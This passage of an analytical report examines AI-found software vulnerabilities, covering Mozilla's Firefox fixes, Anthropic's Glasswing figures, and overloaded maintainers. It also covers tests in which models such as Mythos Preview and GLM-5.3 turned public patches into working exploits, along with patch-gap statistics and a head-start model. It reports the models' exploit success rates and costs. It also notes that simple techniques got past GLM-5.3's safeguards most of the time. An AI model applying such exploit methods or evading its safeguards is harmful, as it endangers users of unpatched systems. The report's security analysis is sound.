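The monthly counts that Willison copied from Mozilla's chart total 420 fixes for the 15 months from January 2025 to March 2026. Mozilla fixed slightly more than that in April 2026 alone, which was about 20 times the 2025 average of 21.5 a month.

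Not every security bug can be turned into a working attack. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Mozilla gives this rating to certain kinds of memory error without trying to build an exploit, and assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. This is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it makes the count a poor measure of how many attacks the fixes prevented.

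An attacker usually needs more than one such bug, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage from a flaw. A full attack has to combine a bug in the page-handling code with another that escapes the sandbox. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the bugs it had found, it succeeded with two of them after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000. Those two exploits worked only with the sandbox and some other protections removed. Mythos Preview was much better at exploitation, so the same bugs would have been more dangerous if an attacker had been using it.

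Few organisations could repeat what Mozilla did in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla described long working days over several months. It was fixing its own program, so it didn't have to persuade outside developers to read its bug reports. It already had machines for automated testing, a process for handling security bugs and a way to deliver updates to hundreds of millions of users. Memory errors also suit this method well, because a computer can detect the crash. A flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices doesn't cause a crash, so someone has to know what the program should do to recognise the error.

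### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source programs that other people maintain. Its dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026) was last updated on 2 November and can be compared with a copy of the figures for 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
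| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Public advisory identifiers issued | 88 | 733 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model has proposed, before anyone has checked it. Six outside firms reproduce the more serious ones and write reports. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, and these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports by November. The last row counts entries in two public catalogues of flaws, CVE and GitHub Security Advisories. This count exceeds the number of fixes because one flaw can have an entry in both catalogues and some entries appear before the patch.

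Review was the first bottleneck. Between the two dates, the models added about 91 candidate flaws a day, but the firms reviewed only about 27. Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It had also confirmed many flaws it had not yet had time to report.

Maintainers were the next bottleneck. They fixed about 3.2 reported flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. By November, 4,458 reported findings had no known fix. At 3.2 fixes a day, maintainers would need almost four years to work through them, even if nobody reported anything else. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, although some of the newer reports may have still been waiting for an answer.

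In May, Anthropic pointed out that most of its reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time a finder allows before publishing a flaw, and it expected many more patches soon. By November, that period had passed for all 1,596 flaws it had reported by May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them.

The true share may be somewhat higher. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss these fixes. Anthropic also discovered in the autumn that many of its reports duplicated others it had made, and it removed the duplicates from the totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The May figure probably still includes some of them.

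Anthropic also wrote in May that serious flaws found with Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. The average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Critics have described much worse results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, and Poireault (2026) repeated the count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The 217 come from Anthropic's public ledger, where the details of each finding appear only after its disclosure period ends. The dashboard's total of 629 is the better count of fixes. VulnCheck also wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard total rose by 208,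 from 421. Most of the 37,966 findings were unchecked candidates that no maintainer had seen, so their lack of fixes is not evidence of how maintainers performed.

VulnCheck also misread the roughly 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as flaws that other people had found while Anthropic was withholding them. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. But Garrity had good reason to complain that the ledger and the dashboard did not agree, since outsiders cannot check most of the totals.

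These figures largely leave out Glasswing's partners. In May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not give a total for fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the programme's largest group of findings has been repaired.

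Organisations do seem to fix their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said they were fast because they did not have to go through volunteers. Anthropic has since fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Neither figure is broken down by severity, and Anthropic's "issues" may include weak settings as well as flaws in code.

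OpenAI has published less than Anthropic. In a 30-day test, its scanner, Codex Security, examined 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a program's code) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). These correspond to Anthropic's candidates, and OpenAI did not say how many led to fixes. Z.ai's ledger lists 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, but these are also discoveries, not fixes, so neither company's figures can be compared with Anthropic's 629 fixes.

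### What volunteer maintainers can absorb

In one month, Mozilla fixed two-thirds as many flaws as the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard had fixed in total by November. Those projects averaged fewer than one fix each. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

In late October the curl project joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. On 5 November curl received 45 findings in one email. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong, because its suggested patch would have created the flaw that the report warned about.

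Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described something real, but only 11% described a vulnerability. This helps explain why maintainers feel swamped by trivial findings even though Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings are true. Anthropic's figure shows that the models rarely invent problems, but it doesn't measure how many of the problems matter, because it includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

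Thirteen days after the curl team received the email, 30 of the 41 real problems no longer needed work, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read a long report and write the fix. Even so, Stenberg was considering leaving the service if its findings stayed so minor.

Paying little attention to such reports is risky because some are correct and serious. In *“ignore the slop”* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg rejected calls to ignore AI-generated reports, arguing that doing so would betray curl's users. Since 26 October, the project has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), he conceded that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws, but he saw no way to avoid it.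 His key maintainers were overloaded, and they could quickly place more than 90% of recent reports below high severity.

The curl project is better staffed than most. Some of its developers sell support for it, and it has had years of outside audits. A library with one part-time maintainer would take longer to handle the same 45 reports, or might not answer them. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. But Anthropic also plans to shorten the disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027, EconoTimes reported. That will put pressure on slow projects and expose the users of those that cannot fix flaws in time.

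### The US clearinghouse

The US government has tried to relieve part of this bottleneck. On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI has found. President Trump had called for it in an executive order on 2 June. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

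The law firm Steptoe explained that the order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, confirm the flaws that scanners report, prioritize fixes and help distribute patches. Inside Privacy reported that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in reports of flaws and aimed in part to reduce duplicate scanning. Two weeks after the launch, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still considered key questions unresolved.

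Removing duplicates would save a lot of work if most finders used the clearinghouse. The Linux kernel's security team, for example, was getting duplicate reports every day by the spring. A shared checking service could also spare small projects from judging every report themselves. It would help less with writing, testing and releasing patches, unless the government paid people to do that too. But a central store of unfixed flaws from many industries would be an unusually valuable target for thieves.

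### Whether more fixes mean more safety

The share of the flaws that attackers have used is one measure of how much the fixes matter. By November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them, or 0.45%. One was a critical flaw that let outsiders read the database of a site running Ghost, software for publishing websites.

VulnCheck took the low number as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, because attackers have less use for a flaw that people have already patched. The number could also rise, since many of the entries are only months old and attackers sometimes turn to old flaws. It would be more informative if VulnCheck had also given the rate for similar flaws that nobody found early.

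The number of fixes can also understate progress, because one design change can protect a program more than many separate repairs. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, which are shared objects that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla made these objects unchangeable by default instead of repairing each case separately. When it later read the logs of its AI searches, it found that the models had repeatedly tried this route and failed. The change blocked a whole family of attacks but counts as at most one fix in the statistics.

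### Are the flaws running out?

Early access would help most if defenders could find nearly every vulnerability before attackers got a comparable model. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison 2026). The history of curl since then is less encouraging.

| Date in 2026 | Who searched | Vulnerabilities in curl |
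|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | 1 |
| By 24 June | Many researchers | 18 fixed in one release, then a record |
| 24 August | The curl team, with Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | None |
| Late August | AISLE, with its own system | 6 |
| 14 October | AISLE | 18 more fixed in one release |
| November | Anthropic, with OSS Scanner | 5, all low severity |

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Within days AISLE had sent 29 reports, six of which became official vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE sells a competing product, but Stenberg confirmed in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that its engineers had found 35 published flaws over about a year, more than anyone else.

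An empty result therefore means that one tool, used in one way, has stopped finding flaws in that program. An attacker with a different tool may still find some. The flaws in curl may be getting less serious, since all five from November were minor. The team had also just raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which by itself reduces the count.

Mozilla is also still fixing bugs in Firefox. It wrote in May that it had not run out of them. In October, Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167, of which 108 were high severity, according to *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) from the Japanese news site Security NEXT.

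These figures are hard to compare with the 271 in April because Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory error, where it used to group many under one number, and has released new versions more often since September. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warned that such counts are not a reliable measure of security. Still, 108 high-severity flaws in one release, six months after Mozilla began using Mythos Preview, suggest that the supply of flaws is not close to running out.

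New kinds of search also turn up new kinds of flaw. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that in October, Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including protections that had been switched off without anyone noticing. Published fixes also help researchers find more flaws. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces a set of flaws, many researchers give them to their models and search for similar mistakes nearby.

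Programmers also keep adding flaws. If a program has *N* flaws at the start of a month, programmers add *a* during the month and the team fixes *f*, it ends the month with

*N* + *a* − *f*

Suppose a browser has 2,000 flaws and new code adds 40 a month. At Firefox's 2025 rate of about 22 fixes a month, the total would grow by 18 a month. One month at April's rate of 423 fixes would cut the total by 383, but if the team then went back to its old rate, the total would return to 2,000 in about 21 months. A burst of repairs during early access therefore has a lasting effect only if the team keeps up the search afterwards or prevents new flaws.

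The 2,000 and the 40 are invented, because Mozilla has not published how fast new code adds flaws. Some of the flaws it found were 15 and 20 years old, which suggests that much of the supply built up slowly and that a fast search could reduce it. OpenAI's scanner produced about one high- or critical-severity finding for every 106 commits, but those findings were unconfirmed, and some of the flaws may have predated the commits. Mozilla planned in May to scan each change as programmers submitted it. Catching flaws before release would lower *a* and spare maintainers from having to fix them later under time pressure.

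### What public models would have found anyway

Some of these repairs would have happened without a gated model. Anthropic's dashboard combines findings from Mythos Preview and the company's other models, including publicly available ones, so the 629 fixes are not all a result of restricted access. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, about one for every eleven of the 202 findings the ledger listed as fixed at the time. In another case, according to VulnCheck, AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

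In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. The results from curl and the 2,100 flaws that businesses patched with Opus 4.7 give him some support. Anthropic accepts that public models can find large numbers of flaws but maintains that they miss the most sophisticated ones.

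Mozilla's results are the best evidence against Schneier. Its system found about 308 of April's bugs with Mythos Preview and about 37 with other models. Anthropic also notes that Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. But Mozilla greatly improved its search system between those two releases, so the change of model does not explain the whole increase. The April counts are also hard to compare, because Mozilla did not say how much searching it did with each model. Once it had fixed a bug that Mythos Preview found, no other model could find that bug in the new code.

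A fair test would run a public model through the same system, with the same budget, on the version of Firefox from before the April fixes, and count how many of the 271 bugs it found. If it found 200, early access to Mythos Preview would have let Mozilla fix 71 bugs that it could not have found with the public model. Mozilla's account does not include such a test, although the old code is still available to anyone.

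## The race between installing a patch and exploiting it

When a project publishes a fix, a second race begins, because attackers can see from the changed code where the flaw was. They then try to build an exploit before the owners of affected machines install the fix. Every fix from a programme like Glasswing carries this risk too.

Developers of open-source software usually publish the corrected code before they put it into a release, so attackers can often start studying a fix days or weeks before ordinary users can install it. With closed programs such as Windows, outsiders first see the change in the update. In both cases the patch gap lasts until the owner has installed the update, which often requires restarting the program or the machine.

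### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Building an exploit from a fix used to be slow work for a few specialists, and defenders distributed updates in the meantime. In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues measured how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone. They used 18 fixes that Mozilla had shipped in Firefox 148 and 149, all in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Each model had three attempts per fix. It first had to crash the old version but not the new one, which proved that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file.

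Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 fixes, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had released the browser update that blocked the first exploit 18 days after publishing the fix. An attacker with the model could have had a working exploit for more than two weeks before ordinary users could update.

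The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program, which is much harder to read. Within six hours, Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the machine, for about $2,200. It built complete exploits for eight of them, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

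Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of these and a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Administrators use such ratings to decide which updates can wait. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers can do.

The tests were easier than a real attack. In the Firefox test, the models attacked the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to escape. Xiao and colleagues told the models which changes were security fixes and how serious each flaw was. An attacker can exploit any of the Windows flaws only if they can already run programs on the machine. The Windows test machine was set to crash immediately after a memory error, which made progress easier to see. A real attacker also has to find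 targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the study tested.

### GLM-5.3 against the complete browser

In October, researchers at Epoch AI ran a more realistic test, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). They asked GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download and that still trailed Mythos Preview at building exploits, to attack the whole of Firefox. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a person logged in to a website.

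GLM-5.3 exploited all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The model also had to work out which changes were security fixes, because Mozilla describes these in its public code as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that GLM-5.3 still recognised the fixes and chose which flaws to use, without any help after the first instruction.

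The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline environment. A criminal would also have to pay for some of this, but could then reuse the setup for each new release.

The six successes were also not fully independent. In every attack on the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 combined a flaw from a published fix with the same unpublished flaw, which got it past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla repaired that second flaw in Firefox 159 after Ament and colleagues reported it, so a later attack would need another way past those protections. The model also needed only one usable fix per release, so the result does not show what share of fixes it could exploit.

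Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them too. They did not take these failures as strong evidence that Chrome was safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

No provider of GLM-5.3 refused or blocked the Epoch AI team's work. In separate tests, described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the Epoch AI team's experience is consistent with their result.

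### How soon attacks begin

The WannaCry attack began 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in equipment that many companies use for remote access, appeared about two weeks after the patch. The security company Mandiant examined 25 N-days in 2020 and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them. A company that installed updates monthly could expect to be patched before many attacks began.

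The average time to exploit has since fallen below zero, meaning that attackers, on average, used a flaw before a patch existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google measured an average of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

This average combines attacks that begin before a patch exists with attacks that begin afterward. Faster installation cannot prevent the first kind, but other attacks often follow. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, as a zero-day, before a patch was available. Three more groups began exploiting it after Microsoft had released patches in late July. Installing those patches quickly could have protected people from these three groups.

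Other companies count from the day a flaw is published. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers used between late 2024 and mid-2026. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026. Figures from the security company Rapid7 for July to September come from its *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* and from Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

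| Source | Period | When attacks began |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdSec | Late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week, 85% within 30 days |
| Garrity | First half of 2026 | 23% on or before the day of publication, with a median of 80 days |
| Rapid7 | Third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week, and an average of three days for high-severity flaws |

Garrity's median is much longer, probably because it includes old flaws. A flaw published in 2021 with its first known attack in 2026 counts as five years. Even so, the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

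Two flaws in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their source code, show how soon attacks can follow disclosure. The first let outsiders change or delete public projects and user data. Attackers began using it in August 2026, shortly after its disclosure, according to *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026). The second, in September, let outsiders read any file on a GitLab server. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attacks started the day after it was disclosed. A company that checked for updates weekly could have found both fixes only after the attacks had begun.

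This speed alone is not evidence of AI use. Attackers were already exploiting more than a third of the flaws in CrowdSec's data within a day, in a period that ended before GLM-5.3 existed. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen 45% in six months. Attackers had exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate as flaws overall (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4%).

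Later evidence is mixed. Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded at the end of September that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Investigators can also miss AI use, since a model-written exploit may look like any other. All these figures predate the emergencies of October 2026.

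### How soon owners install fixes

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart the browser. Even so, the median time from public fix to release was 19 days for the 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied.

Companies often spread Windows updates over several days in case an update breaks something. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages this process, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's enrolled devices. It forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculated that Mythos Preview could have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of the devices received the update.

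Most organisations are slower. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 of them for its 2026 report on data breaches. It looked at flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CyberScoop reports that organisations had fully repaired 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. A Moody's study put the median for known exploited flaws at 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

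The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of repair soon. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was still only nine days.

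Defenders had more to do because the number of cases had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years, but they were not working more slowly. If early access leads to many more patches, it adds to this load. Qualys sells software that automates repairs, so it has an interest in showing that manual work cannot keep up, but Verizon reached a similar conclusion from the same kind of data.

*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of the open serious flaws at 1,293 companies had been open for at least 90 days. This count leaves out flaws that have already been fixed, so it can make patching look slower than it is. A company that fixed 90 of every 100 flaws within a week and ignored the rest would soon have a list made up almost entirely of old ones. The figure does show that flaws still open after the first few months tend to stay open.

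Some companies do not aim to patch quickly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that many firms have got away with slow patching because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap automated attacks would remove that protection.

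### A worked example of exposure

Suppose that the number of machines without a certain patch halves every 30 days. The share still unpatched after *t* days is

*U*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/30)

A quarter of the machines remain unpatched after 60 days and about 6% after 120. If a share *n* of the machines will never get the patch, the formula becomes

*U*(*t*) = *n* + (1 − *n*) × 2^(−*t*/30)

| Days after the patch | Every machine eventually patched | 9% never patched | 20% never patched |
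|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 60 | 25% | 32% | 40% |
| 120 | 6% | 15% | 25% |
| 365 | Less than 0.1% | 9% | 20% |

If 9% of machines are never patched, more than twice as many are still vulnerable after 120 days, and most of those will stay vulnerable. The 9% is Qualys's figure for its long tail, although some of those machines may eventually get the patch. If none of them did, Qualys's figure of 35% still vulnerable at day 28 would mean that the number of other vulnerable machines halved about every 15 days, twice as fast as in the example. But CISA had warned owners that attackers were using the flaws Qualys measured, and owners probably take longer to patch flaws without such a warning.

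The harm also depends on when attackers get an exploit. Summing *U*(*t*) from that day to the end of the year gives the average number of days a machine is open to attack.

| Speed of patching | Day the exploit appears | Every machine eventually patched | 9% never patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 30 days | 59, as with WannaCry | 11 days | 38 days |
| Halves every 30 days | 1 | 42 days | 71 days |
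| Halves every 10 days | 1 | 13 days | 45 days |

If every machine eventually gets the patch, an exploit that arrives on day 1 instead of day 59 makes average exposure almost four times as long. Owners could undo nearly all of that increase by patching three times as fast. They cannot do so if 9% of machines never get the patch, because those machines alone add about 33 days to the average.

An intruder may need only one vulnerable machine. If a company has 50 machines and each has a 6.25% chance of being unpatched after 120 days, the chance that at least one is unpatched is

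1 − (1 − 0.0625)^50

or about 96%. This assumes that the machines are independent, whereas in practice the neglected ones are often concentrated in a few companies, which lowers the figure for the rest. The calculation helps explain how Qualys can find most individual cases closed within a month while Verizon finds that organisations fully repair only a quarter of flaws.

Murphy and Stone recount how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017 through a flaw in Struts, a tool for building web applications. Apache announced the flaw on 6 March. Equifax's staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice the breach.

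### Medical, industrial and abandoned devices

Some devices get fixes very late or not at all. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices, industrial control systems and internet-connected appliances. Many of these devices have fixed maintenance periods, uptime guarantees, or firmware (built-in software) that only the manufacturer can change.

A hospital usually cannot patch the operating system inside an infusion pump on its own. The manufacturer has to adapt the fix to that pump model and test it, and then someone has to take the pump out of use to install it. Meanwhile, anyone can study the original fix. In a factory, scheduling is the bigger problem. If a plant stops for maintenance every six months, a fix that arrives at a random time waits three months on average, even if the equipment's maker supplies it immediately. A wait that long was already risky when exploits took a month to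 build, but if an exploit takes a day, the equipment is vulnerable for almost the entire wait.

Abandoned devices no longer receive patches. Old routers and cameras often contain the same open-source components as current products. When a project fixes a flaw in one of those components, only supported products get the update, and attackers learn about the flaw. Searching for flaws in widely used code can therefore leave owners of abandoned devices worse off, unless attackers already knew about those flaws.

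Attackers still exploit old flaws. In 2025, they most often used flaws more than four years old against developer tools, network devices and hardware, according to VulnCheck figures summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*.

Routers, firewalls and remote-access equipment at the edge of a company's network are directly exposed to the internet. SecurityWeek reported from Verizon's 2025 study that organisations had fully repaired about 54% of the exploited flaws in such equipment, with a median of 32 days, compared with 38% of all flaws on CISA's list. But most edge devices cannot run security software that detects intruders. Kutscher describes attackers who planted a program called BRICKSTORM on these devices and stayed for nearly 400 days. The program often survives restarts and standard clean-up, so a company that installs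 the patch late may block new intruders without removing one already inside.

Owners of such equipment can keep it off the open internet, separate it from the rest of the network, or replace it. In the first half of 2026, CISA issued a directive to US federal agencies about edge devices that their makers no longer support.

### What a gate can do once a fix is public

In June, restricting access to Mythos Preview still helped defenders, because attackers limited to public models had much less chance of turning a given fix into an exploit. Mythos Preview built eight of the Firefox exploits and eight for Windows. Opus 4.8, the strongest public Claude model in the tests, built two for Firefox and none for Windows, even with its safeguards switched off.

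By October, an attacker could do the work on Firefox with GLM-5.3. Restricting one model makes little difference once a freely downloadable one can do the same task, though restrictions may still matter for harder targets, such as Chrome. Ament and colleagues did not test open-weight models on closed-source programs like Windows, but they expect the threat there to grow too. Phone operating systems and router firmware also have patch gaps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, expect attacks on such gaps to increase as open-weight models improve.

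Early access can still help the defenders who write the fixes. A software company with a strong model could test which of its patches are easiest to turn into exploits and ship those first, instead of relying on ratings that assume human attackers. It would also have time to look for the second flaw that an attacker needs, like the one GLM-5.3 used in Firefox. These steps help only if the company takes them before it publishes the fix.

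### Ways to shorten the gap

Software companies have begun to release fixes faster, but this may not be enough. Mozilla moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Google now updates Chrome weekly as well. If Mozilla published fixes evenly through the week and put each one into the next release, a model that needed 48 hours to develop an exploit would finish before the release for 71% of fixes, and a model that needed 12 hours would do so for 93%. In practice, some fixes spend longer in test versions first, and Ament and colleagues recommend moving these to the main release more quickly.

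Developers can also keep a fix private until the release is ready. GLM-5.3 recognized security fixes despite Mozilla's neutral descriptions, so developers would have to hide the code itself, which is awkward for projects that do all their work in public. Keeping a fix private removes only the delay between publishing the fix and releasing it. Microsoft keeps its source code private, but Mythos Preview could still develop exploits from its updates within hours.

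Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched is also getting harder. Open-source projects often use an embargo, in which a few trusted people prepare the patch before telling anyone else about the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. If a rumour is enough to find an exploit, each additional person who knows about the embargo makes an early attack more likely.

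When people cannot install a fix in time, they can sometimes block the attack instead. A virtual patch is a rule in a firewall or similar filter that stops requests that would trigger the flaw. CrowdSec sends such rules to hundreds of thousands of servers, and administrators do not have to restart or change the vulnerable program. Virtual patches suit web servers and some old devices behind a firewall. They are less useful for a flaw in a browser or a kernel, where the attack may not pass through a filter that can recognise it. The flaw remains, so an attacker may find a request that the rule does not cover.

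Organisations can install the most urgent patches first. A CISA directive from 2026 recommends patching within as little as three days when attackers are already using a flaw, can automate the attack or could do serious damage. But waiting for evidence of attacks lets attackers act first. Some organisations patch flaws that are likely to be attacked before CISA lists them. Abbasi counted 63.7 million such repairs in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, but their share of all cases fell from 16.6% to 12.1% because the number of cases grew faster.

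Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws would have a more lasting effect. Programmers can rewrite important components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most of the memory errors that the Firefox and Windows exploits relied on. New processors and compilers can also block whole families of exploits. But rewriting a large program takes years and does nothing for devices already in use. It also would not have prevented the GitLab flaw of September, because that program checked file names incorrectly, a mistake programmers can make in any language.

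## Calculating the head start: two models and a worked estimate

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses the race between defenders and attackers as a condition on three times, all counted from the day the chosen defenders first get a restricted model:

*T*P < min(*T*S, τ)

*T*P is the time those defenders need to turn the model into working protection, including finding flaws, writing patches and installing them. *T*S is the time until capable attackers have an adequate substitute by any route, including theft. τ (tau) is the length of the access window. The defenders' head start is the shorter of *T*S and τ, written min(*T*S, τ).

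The developer chooses τ, but nobody knows the other two times in advance, so Commey treats them as exponential random variables, which means each has a constant hazard rate. Defenders finish at a rate of μ (mu) per month, so they take 1/μ months on average. Attackers get a substitute at a rate of λ (lambda) per month, so they wait 1/λ months on average.

The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*) d*t*, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λ*t*). If the two times are independent, the chance of both is the product. Adding up the products from the first day to the day of release gives the chance that the defenders finish in time:

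∫₀^τ μe^(−μ*t*) e^(−λ*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

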